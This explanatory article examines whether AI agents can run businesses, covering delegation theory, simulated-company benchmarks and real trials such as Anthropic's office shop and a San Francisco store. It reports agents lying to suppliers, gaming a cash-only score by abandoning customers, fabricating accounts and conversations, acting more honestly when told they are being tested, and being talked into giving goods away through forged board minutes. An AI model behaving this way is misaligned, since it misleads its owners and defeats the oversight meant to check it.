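# Can AI agents run companies and invest for people? The evidence and the limits of full delegation

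## What does it mean to let an AI agent run a company or a portfolio?

An AI agent is a language model given tools, memory and a goal, which takes many steps without being told each one. Its tools may include a web browser, an email account, a company's bank account or a brokerage account, and with these it can order inventory, answer customers, hire a contractor or buy shares. At least one startup has put such agents in charge of real shops, and the head of OpenAI has said publicly that an AI will one day do his job better than he does. For centuries, owners have hired managers to run their businesses and invest their money, and economists have a well-developed theory of what goes wrong when they do. Much, but not all, of that theory also applies to software.

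### Owners and delegates

Economists call the person or organisation for whom someone acts the principal. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting a delegate, the agent, to serve the principal's interests when the principal cannot see or specify everything. For example, a mechanic knows whether a car's brakes need replacing, the owner does not, and the mechanic earns more by replacing them. The owner can watch the work, pay for a second opinion, or pick a garage that offers a guarantee. Each option takes someone's time or money, and some unnecessary brake jobs still happen. In 1976 the economists Jensen and Meckling divided these "agency costs" into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding (the guarantee), and a residual loss, which is the value still lost because the agent decides differently from how the principal would have.

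An AI agent draws no salary and has no career to advance, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as having no interests of its own, which are the usual source of trouble in delegation. The paper still identifies two problems. First, the owner cannot write down everything she wants, and the agent pursues what she did write, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly closes them unresolved. Second, the agent reads things the owner never sees, such as a supplier's web page, and may act on information she would have rejected.

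It may be too quick to say that an AI agent has no interests of its own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) allows for an agent whose objective conflicts with its user's and which gradually persuades an inattentive user to approve risky actions. The owner's practical position is much the same either way, because she has to check the agent's work, and checking takes time and effort. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an AI agent may also keep learning after the owner has handed over authority, a problem the car owner mostly doesn't have, since a mechanic changes little from one month to the next.

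### A scale of delegation

Delegation comes in degrees, and engineers have graded them for a long time. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the habit back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled work under the sea. For companies and portfolios four steps are enough:

1. The agent advises, and a person decides and acts.
2. The agent proposes an action and carries it out once a person has approved it.
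3. The agent acts by itself within set limits, and a person watches and can stop or reverse it.
4. The agent decides and acts, and no human approves individual decisions. This is full delegation.

The sale of an investor's bond fund shows how the four steps of delegation differ. At step one, the agent writes a memo recommending the sale. At step two, the agent prepares a sell order for the investor to approve. At step three, the agent sells without asking if the trade is under an agreed size, and the investor can buy the fund back. At step four, the agent sells the fund and the investor learns of it from the quarterly statement.

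Real arrangements exist on every step, though the middle two are easier to find in programming than in business. Two examples belong on step one. The United Arab Emirates permits non-voting AI observers on company boards, according to a 2025 article by the consultancy BCG. Kai-Fu Lee, who heads the Chinese company 01.AI, has built an in-house "Kaifu AI" that summarizes meetings he did not attend, according to Huxiu's *21世纪CEO会否被AI取代？* (2026), an essay on whether AI will replace chief executives.

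Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has operated at steps two and three. In its manual mode it asks for permission before it acts, and users grant 97% of those requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which draws on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, reports that experienced users tend to stop approving each action and instead let the agent run, interrupting when something looks wrong, which is step three. The Decoder reported from the same study that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose with experience.

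The shops and cafés of the startup Andon Labs are on step four, since agents run them with no human decision-makers, according to its co-founder in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Defining AI Agents* (2026) nonetheless repeats an earlier judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The two sources seem to disagree mostly about what "fully autonomous" means. Under the strictest definition, from Feng and colleagues, the user of a fully autonomous agent can only read its logs and switch it off. Andon Labs does more than that, because it formally employs the staff its agent hired and guarantees their pay.

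An agent's place on this scale is a poor guide to its ability. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent may have to consult its user before each action, while a weak one may run unattended on a simple task. The scale also doesn't measure how much an agent has access to. An agent that can only move money between two index funds, but needs no approval to do so, is on step four and can do limited harm. One with access to the whole treasury is on step two if it needs a signature, and the harm it can do then depends largely on how carefully the signatory reads.

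### Formal and real authority

The steps describe who has the right to decide, but someone else can make the decisions in practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) called the right to decide formal authority and the effective control over decisions real authority. In their example of a large company, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions send them.

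Their model shows how this happens without anyone breaking a rule. A principal and an agent have to pick one project from several that look alike beforehand, some of them much worse than doing nothing. Each can put effort into finding out which is which. The principal learns the truth with probability *E*, the agent with probability *e*. The principal's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The agent's favourite is worth only *αB* to her on average, where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests agree. If she is informed, she takes her own favourite, whatever the agent proposes. If she is not, she would be choosing blind, so she accepts the proposal of an informed agent. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

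*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

In an invented example, the best project is worth £100,000, the agent finds out the truth nine times in ten (*e* = 0.9), and *α* is 0.8. An owner who properly investigates half the time can expect £86,000, compared with £72,000 if she never investigates. Her attention is therefore worth £14,000, and she is better off not investigating if her time costs more than that. If the agent improves, so that *e* is 0.99 and *α* is 0.95, the same attention is worth only about £3,000.

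A better agent therefore gives the owner less reason to check it, so she loses real authority sooner, even though her formal authority is unchanged. If she stops checking altogether (*E* = 0), she receives what the same agent would have given her if she had signed away the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole had human subordinates in mind, so applying their model to AI agents is an inference, but the arithmetic does not depend on the subordinate being human. On these numbers she has not made a mistake, but her estimate of *α* may become wrong without her noticing, because an owner who stops investigating also stops learning whether the agent's choices still suit her.

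Overload and urgency have the same effect, and an owner with dozens of fast agents faces both. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), designers still have to determine how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue.

Aghion and Tirole also analysed something close to step three, which they called contingent delegation. The agent starts without prior approval, and the principal may stop the project afterwards, at a cost. She will then overrule the agent only when the gain exceeds the cost of reversal. Suppose cancelling a supplier's contract costs £10,000 and the supplier she would have preferred saves £4,000. She lets the contract stand, although she disagrees with it. A veto is therefore less useful the harder a decision is to undo. The same veto gives her much less control over closing a factory than over selling a widely traded share.

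Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep the final signature. Park adds the vendor, a party missing from the 1997 model, whose training of the AI limits what it will recommend, and calls the result "stacked delegation". A firm can rewrite its instructions to the AI but cannot renegotiate that training. Park tested the idea with 20 two-option decision scenarios on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Meta's Llama. Llama was tested before and after alignment training, in which a developer steers a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. After that training, Llama was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The commercial models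 were about as rigid or more so, but the evidence linking this to their training is indirect, because Park had no versions from before alignment training to compare.

One old argument for delegation is weaker when the delegate is software. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate works harder at finding good projects when nobody can overrule him. An AI agent presumably needs no such encouragement, but the people working beside it might. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) reworks the model so that a principal chooses whether an AI or a human employee makes the decision. When she needs the employee to keep making an effort, she becomes more likely to give him the decision, even though the AI's choice is better aligned with her interests.

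### What the work consists of

"Running" a company or a portfolio covers at least five kinds of work.

| Part of the work | Chief executive | Investor |
|---|---|---|
| Routine operation | Pricing, purchasing, customer support, payroll | Gathering data, placing orders, reporting |
| Allocation of money | Budgets, hiring, long-term investment | How much to hold of what, and when to sell |
| Negotiation | Suppliers, lenders, unions, acquisitions | Fees, loan terms, the price of a private deal |
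| Choice of goals | What the firm is for and which risks it takes | What the money is for, by when, and how large a loss is bearable |
| Answering for the result | To the board, owners, staff and courts | To clients and regulators |

Human firms delegate some of these parts more than others. Aghion and Tirole observed that division managers very often control manufacturing, purchasing and short-term investment, while headquarters has traditionally kept control of long-term investment, advertising and bargaining with unions. They argue that headquarters keeps these decisions because the choice a division manager prefers can be bad for the rest of the firm.

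Plans for AI-run companies divide the work similarly. The startup Skyfall AI intends to buy a small business and put its AI in charge of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while humans keep the legal duties, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). Skyfall also set the goal, which is to double revenue within six months. BCG expects that even in future firms with no human employees, human founders will define the mission and take on fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else. In both cases, "the AI runs the company" refers mainly to the upper rows of the table.

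Some of a chief executive's job doesn't fit well in any row. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, let an AI answer his Slack messages and emails under the label "Sam's AI" and pulled back almost immediately. According to TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*, he did so because he did not want to give up dealing with people, and the quality of the replies had little to do with it.

### Who expects AI chief executives

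Altman has also been the most quoted forecaster on the subject, and his statements have changed. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), recorded that October, he said "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive, and predicted that AI would mostly run a significant division in a "small single-digit number of years". Angelo's *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (2026) reports that he told a New Delhi summit in February 2026 that superintelligence would at some point do the job better than any executive, "certainly me". By July he was saying that people "don't really want an AI CEO". Only part of his position had changed, although The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* presents this as a straight reversal. In the October interview he had already said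 that people trust other people more than they trust an AI, and had offered to stay on as the public face while the AI made the decisions. But he had become less optimistic about AI's ability to make those decisions. In October he thought AI might be "pretty good pretty soon" at most of them, and in July he said that AIs "really deeply struggle with" the kind of judgement people are good at.

Other forecasts vary just as much. Lichtenberg reported that in June 2026 Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said full replacement was zero years away for a vending-machine business, two for a company like Walmart and five for health care. BCG would not say whether the first AI-only firm was five or 15 years away. Huxiu contrasts Sundar Pichai of Google, who thinks a chief executive's work may be among the easier things for AI to do, with Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who finds a company run entirely by AI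 far-fetched. Stuff's *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg is training an agent to do part of his job at Meta. It also judges that earlier "AI CEOs" at the games company NetDragon and the drinks company Dictador were probably publicity stunts. Nearly all of these people sell AI or advice about it, so their forecasts are weak evidence in either direction.

They are also often answering different questions. One is whether agents can do the work, which can be measured and depends on the part of the work, the model and the date. Feng and colleagues propose giving an agent a task with no human help, then adding approvals, then consultation, until its success rate passes a chosen threshold. The least help it needs determines its level of autonomy. Another question is whether both sides of a dealing should send agents. Testing a single agent cannot settle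 this, because two excellent negotiators might still remove whatever made the negotiation useful to the people they represent. A third is who answers for the result. When BCG surveyed the matter in 2025, no jurisdiction recognised an AI as a legal person, so even a faultless agent would have needed a human to sign the contract.

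## How well do agents run simulated companies?

To measure whether an agent can do a manager's work, many researchers have started with simulated companies. A simulation puts nobody's savings at risk, runs a year of trading in far less than a year, and can give every model the same market. But its designers choose what customers want and how rivals respond, so a score reflects those choices as well as the agent's skill.

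### A software startup in 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts agents in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. NovaMind starts with no customers and $1 million in cash. The agent runs it for 500 simulated days and is scored on the cash in the bank at the end. If the balance drops below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops. The data company Turing has an unrelated test, also called CEO Bench, which sets office tasks inside a fictional firm named Cirrus Sleep.

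The agent works one week at a time and can do as much as it likes before moving on to the next. It queries a company database of 19 tables and writes its own code to analyse the data. It also has 34 tools that let it set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add server capacity, negotiate with large customers and post on social media. At the start of each week, the test software clears the agent's history, leaving only its instructions and a memory file it writes for itself. If the agent raised prices earlier and didn't note why, it has to work out the reason again from the database.

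NovaMind's potential customers fall into 26 groups with different budgets and standards, which the agent cannot look up. Each customer has a minimum quality *q*(*C*) that he or she will accept at a price *C*, and the minimum rises with the price. An ordinary customer subscribes only if the price is within budget and

*Q* ≥ *q*(*C*),

where *Q* is the quality that this customer experiences. Outages, unanswered support tickets and advertisements inside the product all lower *Q*. Customers reconsider at each monthly bill and cancel if no plan passes the test. The agent has to infer all this from sales records, cancellations and complaints.

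The difference *Q* − *q*(*C*) is the customer's satisfaction, which gradually changes the company's reputation. The simulator calculates the number of new prospects by multiplying reputation by the combined effect of advertising and word of mouth, and by several other factors, such as the state of the economy and the room left in the market. Halving the company's reputation therefore halves the number of new prospects each advertising dollar brings in. A month of outages raises the cost of growth for some time afterwards, but this doesn't appear in that month's accounts.

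Research projects also take days or weeks, and their benefit depends partly on luck. In its best run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had spent the company's cash down to about $626,000 by day 30, before the investments paid off. An agent that judged its strategy by the bank balance would have abandoned it at that point.

From time to time, a competitor also raises the quality that customers expect. Some of these increases follow a preset pattern, while others respond to the agent and cancel 20% to 50% of the improvement it has built up in NovaMind's product. Improvements made for one customer group are harder to copy than general ones. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor in a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the task became much easier.

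### Who stayed in business

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The table shows six of the models alongside the researchers' two points of comparison.

| Manager | Bankrupt runs | Final cash, best run | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million | 294 |
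| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max (Alibaba) | 0 of 3 | $365,000 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 2 of 3 | $33,000 | 401 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3 of 3 | 0 | 36 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | – | $15.8 million | 500 |
| Estimated ceiling | – | about $2.2 billion | – |

Only the first three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Qwen 3.7 Max, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never went bankrupt, but each lost more than 60% of the owner's money even in its best run.

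The better agents did some of the things a good manager would do. On day 231, Opus 4.8 grouped subscribers by plan and by how long they had stayed, and found that 71% of its early customers on one plan were cancelling, against 3% on another. It used those rates to forecast the following week's income. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, which the competitor copies more slowly, while Grok 4.20 spent 11%. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three of the weakest models. Those three spent less of their advertising money on the best channel than they would have by choosing at random. These comparisons involve only a few models, so they suggest what good management in NovaMind looks like but don't prove that any one habit caused the results.

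GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the second-best score, grew quickly but then let its customer base shrink, and by day 420 it had no customers. Opus 4.8 reached zero even earlier. Only cash on the last day counts, so ending without customers didn't lower their scores, but an owner who still wanted a business on day 501 would have had cash and no customers. The agents did what their instructions rewarded, much like the support agent that closes tickets without resolving them. Fable 5 still had paying customers in the final week, which arguably makes its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol larger than the $1.3 million in the table.

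### Three runs in one market

The cash figures are each model's best of three runs, but an owner would get only one. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies failed around day 190, so its average was about $3.8 million if bankruptcies count as zero. Three runs are also too few to estimate risk well, since one bankruptcy in three is statistically consistent with a true failure rate between about 1% and 90%. Fable 5 may be a safer manager than GPT-5.6 Sol, but these results are not enough to show it.

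All the runs used the same random seed, the number a simulator uses to generate chance events. Market research, for example, uncovers the hidden customer groups in the same order every time. The agents' choices still led to very different companies, but no model's approach was tested in a second market.

The results also changed between versions. The June 2026 project page, *CEO-Bench* (2026), listed GPT-5.5 among the three leading models, but in the revised paper its best completed run ends with $33,260. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported that the fixed rules beat nearly all the models in the first results. In the revised paper, they beat every model. The June page also said that one of Fable 5's runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and that some requests in the other two went to Opus 4.8 after refusals. The revised paper lists one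 bankruptcy for Fable 5, which may or may not be the run that stopped. If the other two runs are the same in both versions, Opus 4.8 contributed to Fable 5's score, the best in the table.

An agent's performance also depends on the software around the model. Chen and colleagues got most of their results with a minimal program of their own. When they ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, both agents took far fewer steps per simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspect that the cause was the products' built-in instructions, which were written for programming. An owner who wants to know how well Fable 5 runs a company would therefore need to know which program it runs in, and a poor score may come from a problem that an engineer can fix quickly.

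### Losing to a set of rules

No agent beat a strategy of a few fixed rules. Under these rules, the company uses one price list, sells to one customer group, spends a set amount each day on development and advertising while it has enough cash, and adjusts server capacity to recent use. It does no market research and never negotiates.

But Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of these rules in the same simulator, on the same seed, and reported the best, while no agent had 24 attempts. The rules also used the simulator's own table to put their advertising in whichever channel works best for the chosen group. The agents had to estimate how well each channel worked from sales data. So the $15.8 million is roughly what a simple plan earns for somebody who already knows the market, and it is weak evidence that such rules would beat Fable 5 in a market that neither had seen. The result does show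 that the agents missed something fairly basic, since any of them could have picked one good customer group and invested in it steadily.

The $2.2 billion ceiling is even looser. Chen and colleagues assumed that the company wins all 26 customer groups at the highest prices they will accept and keeps them throughout. They then subtracted the costs and multiplied the remaining $4.5 billion by 0.49 to allow for friction. Their plan starts every research project on day one, at a total cost of $9.2 million, when the company has $1 million. They call the ceiling an approximate calculation of headroom and leave out cash-flow constraints. There is clearly room above $12.6 million, but nobody has shown that a player starting with $1 million could come close to the ceiling.

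A human score would be more informative than either yardstick. Chen and colleagues write that the agent faces the same challenges as a human running the company, but they report no results from a human player. The newest models in their ranking are from mid-2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced theirs.

A second startup simulator, YC-Bench, gave similar results with older models. The agent is chief executive of a firm with $200,000 and eight employees. *How Top AI Models Survived a Year‑Long Virtual Startup Simulation*, SuanNi's summary of the benchmark, reports that three of twelve models made a profit over a simulated year.

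### A year with one vending machine

Andon Labs, the startup whose agents run real shops, has a longer series of results from a much smaller business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025), the first version of its test, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made money in most runs but that every model sometimes failed badly. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders, or went into "meltdown" loops, and rarely recovered. These failures did not cluster around when the model's working memory filled up, so a lack of memory was probably not the cause.

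The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. The agent starts with $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco, for which it pays a fee of $2 a day. Its score is the money in its account after a year, but the run ends early if it cannot pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. The agent searches for wholesalers, orders by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices, while demand varies with the weekday, season and weather. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to switch the goods after agreeing to a deal. Honest suppliers still bargain hard, trusted ones go out of business, and customers write in for refunds. One run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

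The best scores for running a simulated vending machine business have roughly tripled in a year. Google's Gemini 3, from late 2025, made $5,478, and Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017 in early 2026, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515. The highest published score is now $16,484, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in November in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The straight line that Andon Labs had fitted to the successive record scores by September rises by $822 a month.

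Agents' mistakes have changed along with their scores. Andon Labs finds that the top models work at a steady rate all year, show no sign of the old breakdowns, and differ from the other models mainly in how cheaply they buy. Some get low prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers, and some also lie to suppliers.

Newer models do not reliably run a simulated business better than older ones. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six runs, less than the $11,182 of its predecessor, Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, 93% of Astra's score, and a simulated year cost $104 in fees with Sol, compared with $810 with Astra. Here too, small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Opus 5 is ahead of the older Opus 4.7 by $245, but the margin of error on Opus 5's score is more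 than $2,000.

Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, based on the machine making $206 a day for 302 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls this a "strong human strategy" and concludes that even top models capture only a small fraction of what a skilled person could make, but the figure does not come from a person who played the game. Gemini 4 Carbon has reached about 26% of the estimate. If the record kept rising by $822 a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000, although a straight line through a handful of models is a poor basis for such a long forecast.

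Models rank differently on Vending-Bench 2 and CEO-Bench, so an agent's score in one business is weak evidence of how it would do in another. Claude Fable 5 came top among the agents running NovaMind, CEO-Bench's simulated software company, but made only about $5,700 with the vending machine. Opus 4.7 is third on Andon Labs' September Vending-Bench 2 list with $10,937, but its best of three NovaMind runs ended with $70,620 of its original $1 million. Chen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A vending agent that has found a workable supplier can profit steadily by repeating the same purchases, whereas NovaMind has to lose money for weeks first. Opus 4.7 cut spending early at NovaMind to protect its cash, which does little harm to a shop with reliable sales but deprives a startup of the investment it needs.

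### Against human players

Two other simulations do have human scores, and they point in opposite directions.

Back Bay Battery is a common exercise in business-school strategy courses. Players run a battery maker and must weigh this year's profit against the company's position in a changing technology. Strategy researchers tested 34 language models on it, masking identifying details to make the models less likely to recognise the exercise. Later models generally did better than earlier ones. Several reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, including o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, scored above the average for past MBA classes.

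People did much better than the agents available in late 2025 at Mini Amusement Parks, a simulator from Skyfall AI in which the player builds and runs a theme park. Skyfall is the startup that wants to put its own AI in charge of a small business, so it had little reason to make agents look bad, though it may have had some reason to show that there is room for a better one.

The two results can both be right. A classroom exercise has to fit into a class, so it limits the number of decisions and provides most of the relevant information. In the theme park and at NovaMind, the player must find out how the simulated world works by acting in it, and early mistakes keep costing money. If that explains the difference, agents are already good at the analysis that managers learn in courses but were, at least in 2025, much worse at learning an unfamiliar business from scratch. An MBA class is also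 a modest standard, since most students have never run a company. Nobody seems to have tested experienced managers and a late-2026 model in the same simulator.

### Agents that recognise the test

Claude Fable 5.2 finished twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, with $9,628. According to 新智元, which cites a post by Andon Labs, the model recognized the test and recalled the paper about it, including that every product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, the rate at which sales fall as the price rises. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible set-up and customer complaints as exam questions. Both reactions fit the published description of the test, which includes failing suppliers and demands for refunds.

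Fable 5.2 was also too cautious. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and it bargained so weakly that it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the model's low score to this caution.

Agents can also behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by peralice, describes an experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line at the top of its instructions mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made hardly any difference to the previous model, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work, which peralice calls very tentative, took a couple of days and covered only one such task. If the effect is general, though,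 a model running a real company may earn more, and less honestly, than its simulation results suggest, and this gap will grow as models get better at spotting simulations.

### From a simulated company to a real one

These tests are easier than running a real company in some ways, but an agent that fails at NovaMind would not necessarily fail at a real startup. NovaMind's product is represented by a single quality number, so the agent never has to think of a new product. Chen and colleagues left out fundraising, security and legal compliance. The agent is also given its goal, to maximise cash by a fixed date, and doesn't have to answer to anyone afterwards. Of the five kinds of work in a chief executive's job, the simulations cover routine operation, allocating money and some negotiation.

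In other ways the tests are harder than running a real business. Andon Labs deliberately includes dishonest suppliers in its simulated market, and the agent's instructions rule out any help from the company that owns the machine. A real owner could answer questions or lend the agent a bookkeeper. But simulated people can also be too easy to deal with. Chen and colleagues object that the suppliers in Vending-Bench are themselves language models, which may reward an agent for promises that no real wholesaler would believe, so they used explicit rules for almost everything at NovaMind.

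A profit in a simulator is therefore best read as evidence that an agent can follow a plan for a long time and do the arithmetic, which models could not reliably do in early 2025. It doesn't show that real customers will buy from the agent. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a December 2026 test with real money, three of the newest models started 15 small businesses. All 15 lost money in the first 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

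## What happened when agents were given real businesses?

Other agents have worked on real businesses for much longer than 77 hours, starting with a small office shop in early 2025. Most of these businesses lost money or earned nothing, and people stepped in more often than the phrase "AI-run" suggests.

### A shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

Project Vend started with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed the shop for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack. It began with a fixed sum and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Staff from Andon Labs stocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler.

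Claudius lost money. Its steepest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others began wanting them too. The agent bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid, because it quoted prices without research. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Customers talked it into offering discount codes, including 25% off for Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius said it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

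For a time, the agent told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On 31 March 2025 it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how the agent recovered.

Anthropic blamed the losses partly on missing tools and partly on the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to say yes. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that partly tested this diagnosis. The company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it a database of customers and suppliers, a web browser, and a display of what each item in stock had cost. New instructions made it check costs and delivery times before answering a request. Prices rose, waits grew longer, and most of the loss-making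 weeks disappeared. The business expanded to New York and London. But the improvement has no single clear cause, because Anthropic changed many things at once and its employees were also getting tired of pestering the agent for deals.

Giving Claudius a boss probably didn't help. Anthropic had an agent called Seymour Cash set sales targets and decide on requests for lenient treatment of customers. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved such requests about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and tended to miss many of the same problems, which is a difficulty for any owner who hopes to save on supervision by having one copy of a model watch another.

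Humans still did some of the managing. Claudius could not make payments, so it had to ask a person before each purchase, which puts its buying on step two of the four-step scale. Employees also stopped it from making legal mistakes. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until somebody told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support".

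### Three weeks with journalists

The Wall Street Journal was the first outside organisation to try the vending machine, which ran in its newsroom for three weeks from mid-November 2025. The columnist Joanna Stern stocked it, kept the inventory up to date and described the trial in an article that To Vima republished. The first version of the agent, Claudius, ran on Sonnet 3.7 and followed its rules while only a few people could message it. Stern then gave nearly 70 journalists access. One of them persuaded Claudius, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule to demand that it stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Claudius also bought and gave away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

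After a week, Anthropic brought in Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while the agents refused price cuts and special orders. Then a reporter produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Cash discussed the documents with Claudius and accepted them, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because its working memory had filled up. That may be right, but Backlund and Petersson had found no link between full memory and breakdowns in their first vending simulation. Another explanation is that Claudius had no reliable way to tell its owner's instructions from a customer's, whereas a human shop assistant who received board minutes from a customer would call the owner to check.

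The newsroom was an unusually hostile place to sell snacks, because the journalists were trying to break the machine and Anthropic wanted them to. Ordinary customers would try less hard. But a larger business would have more to steal, and its attackers would not publish their methods.

### Is office vending solved?

In June 2026, Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune that he didn't "actually think humans can do much better" at running the office vending machine. He may be right about this machine, which sells a few products to a small, mostly friendly group and had largely stopped having loss-making weeks by the end of 2025. But Lichtenberg, who reported the remark, gives no sales or profit figures and mentions no human who ran the same machine. Petersson also said the business was going so well after six months that it had become a bit boring. Those six months ended around December 2025,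 when Anthropic was still describing how its staff had to rescue the agents and the newsroom machine had just gone bankrupt.

Fortune ran a small test before that interview. About 25 editors and reporters asked an Andon agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference, and tried to trick it. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery, which suggests some progress since the newsroom. It did worse at tracking dozens of orders at once. It recorded some items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson said Vendo is very good with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel, which is a serious limitation in a manager.

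### Andon Market

For its next project, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). It monitors the shop through security cameras. In August it still ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic had stronger models by then. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name 13 days after the shop opened in April, the agent made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. It took broken tools and strategic doubts to a human "Board".

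Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders called that unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, and they were right. Luna spent about $13,000 in its first month, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. By September, $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained, and revenue was far below what the shop paid to use the model, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that rate of loss, about $8,000 a month, the money would run out in spring 2027, about two years before the lease ends. The true loss may be larger. Two full-time wages and the rent on a San Francisco shopping street would probably exceed $8,000 a month by themselves, so Andon Labs may be paying some of the costs separately.

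Luna's mistakes are mostly in choosing and buying stock, as in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The SFGate reporter compared the goods to joke Christmas presents and found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. But some of the trouble comes from the experiment's design. Customers have to pick up a telephone and tell Luna what they are buying, even with a clerk standing next to them. When the reporter asked for an Olipop soda, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. An owner who only wanted profit would get rid of the telephone. According to Sources, Andon Labs has no technical need for it and keeps it because it wants people to experience paying an AI.

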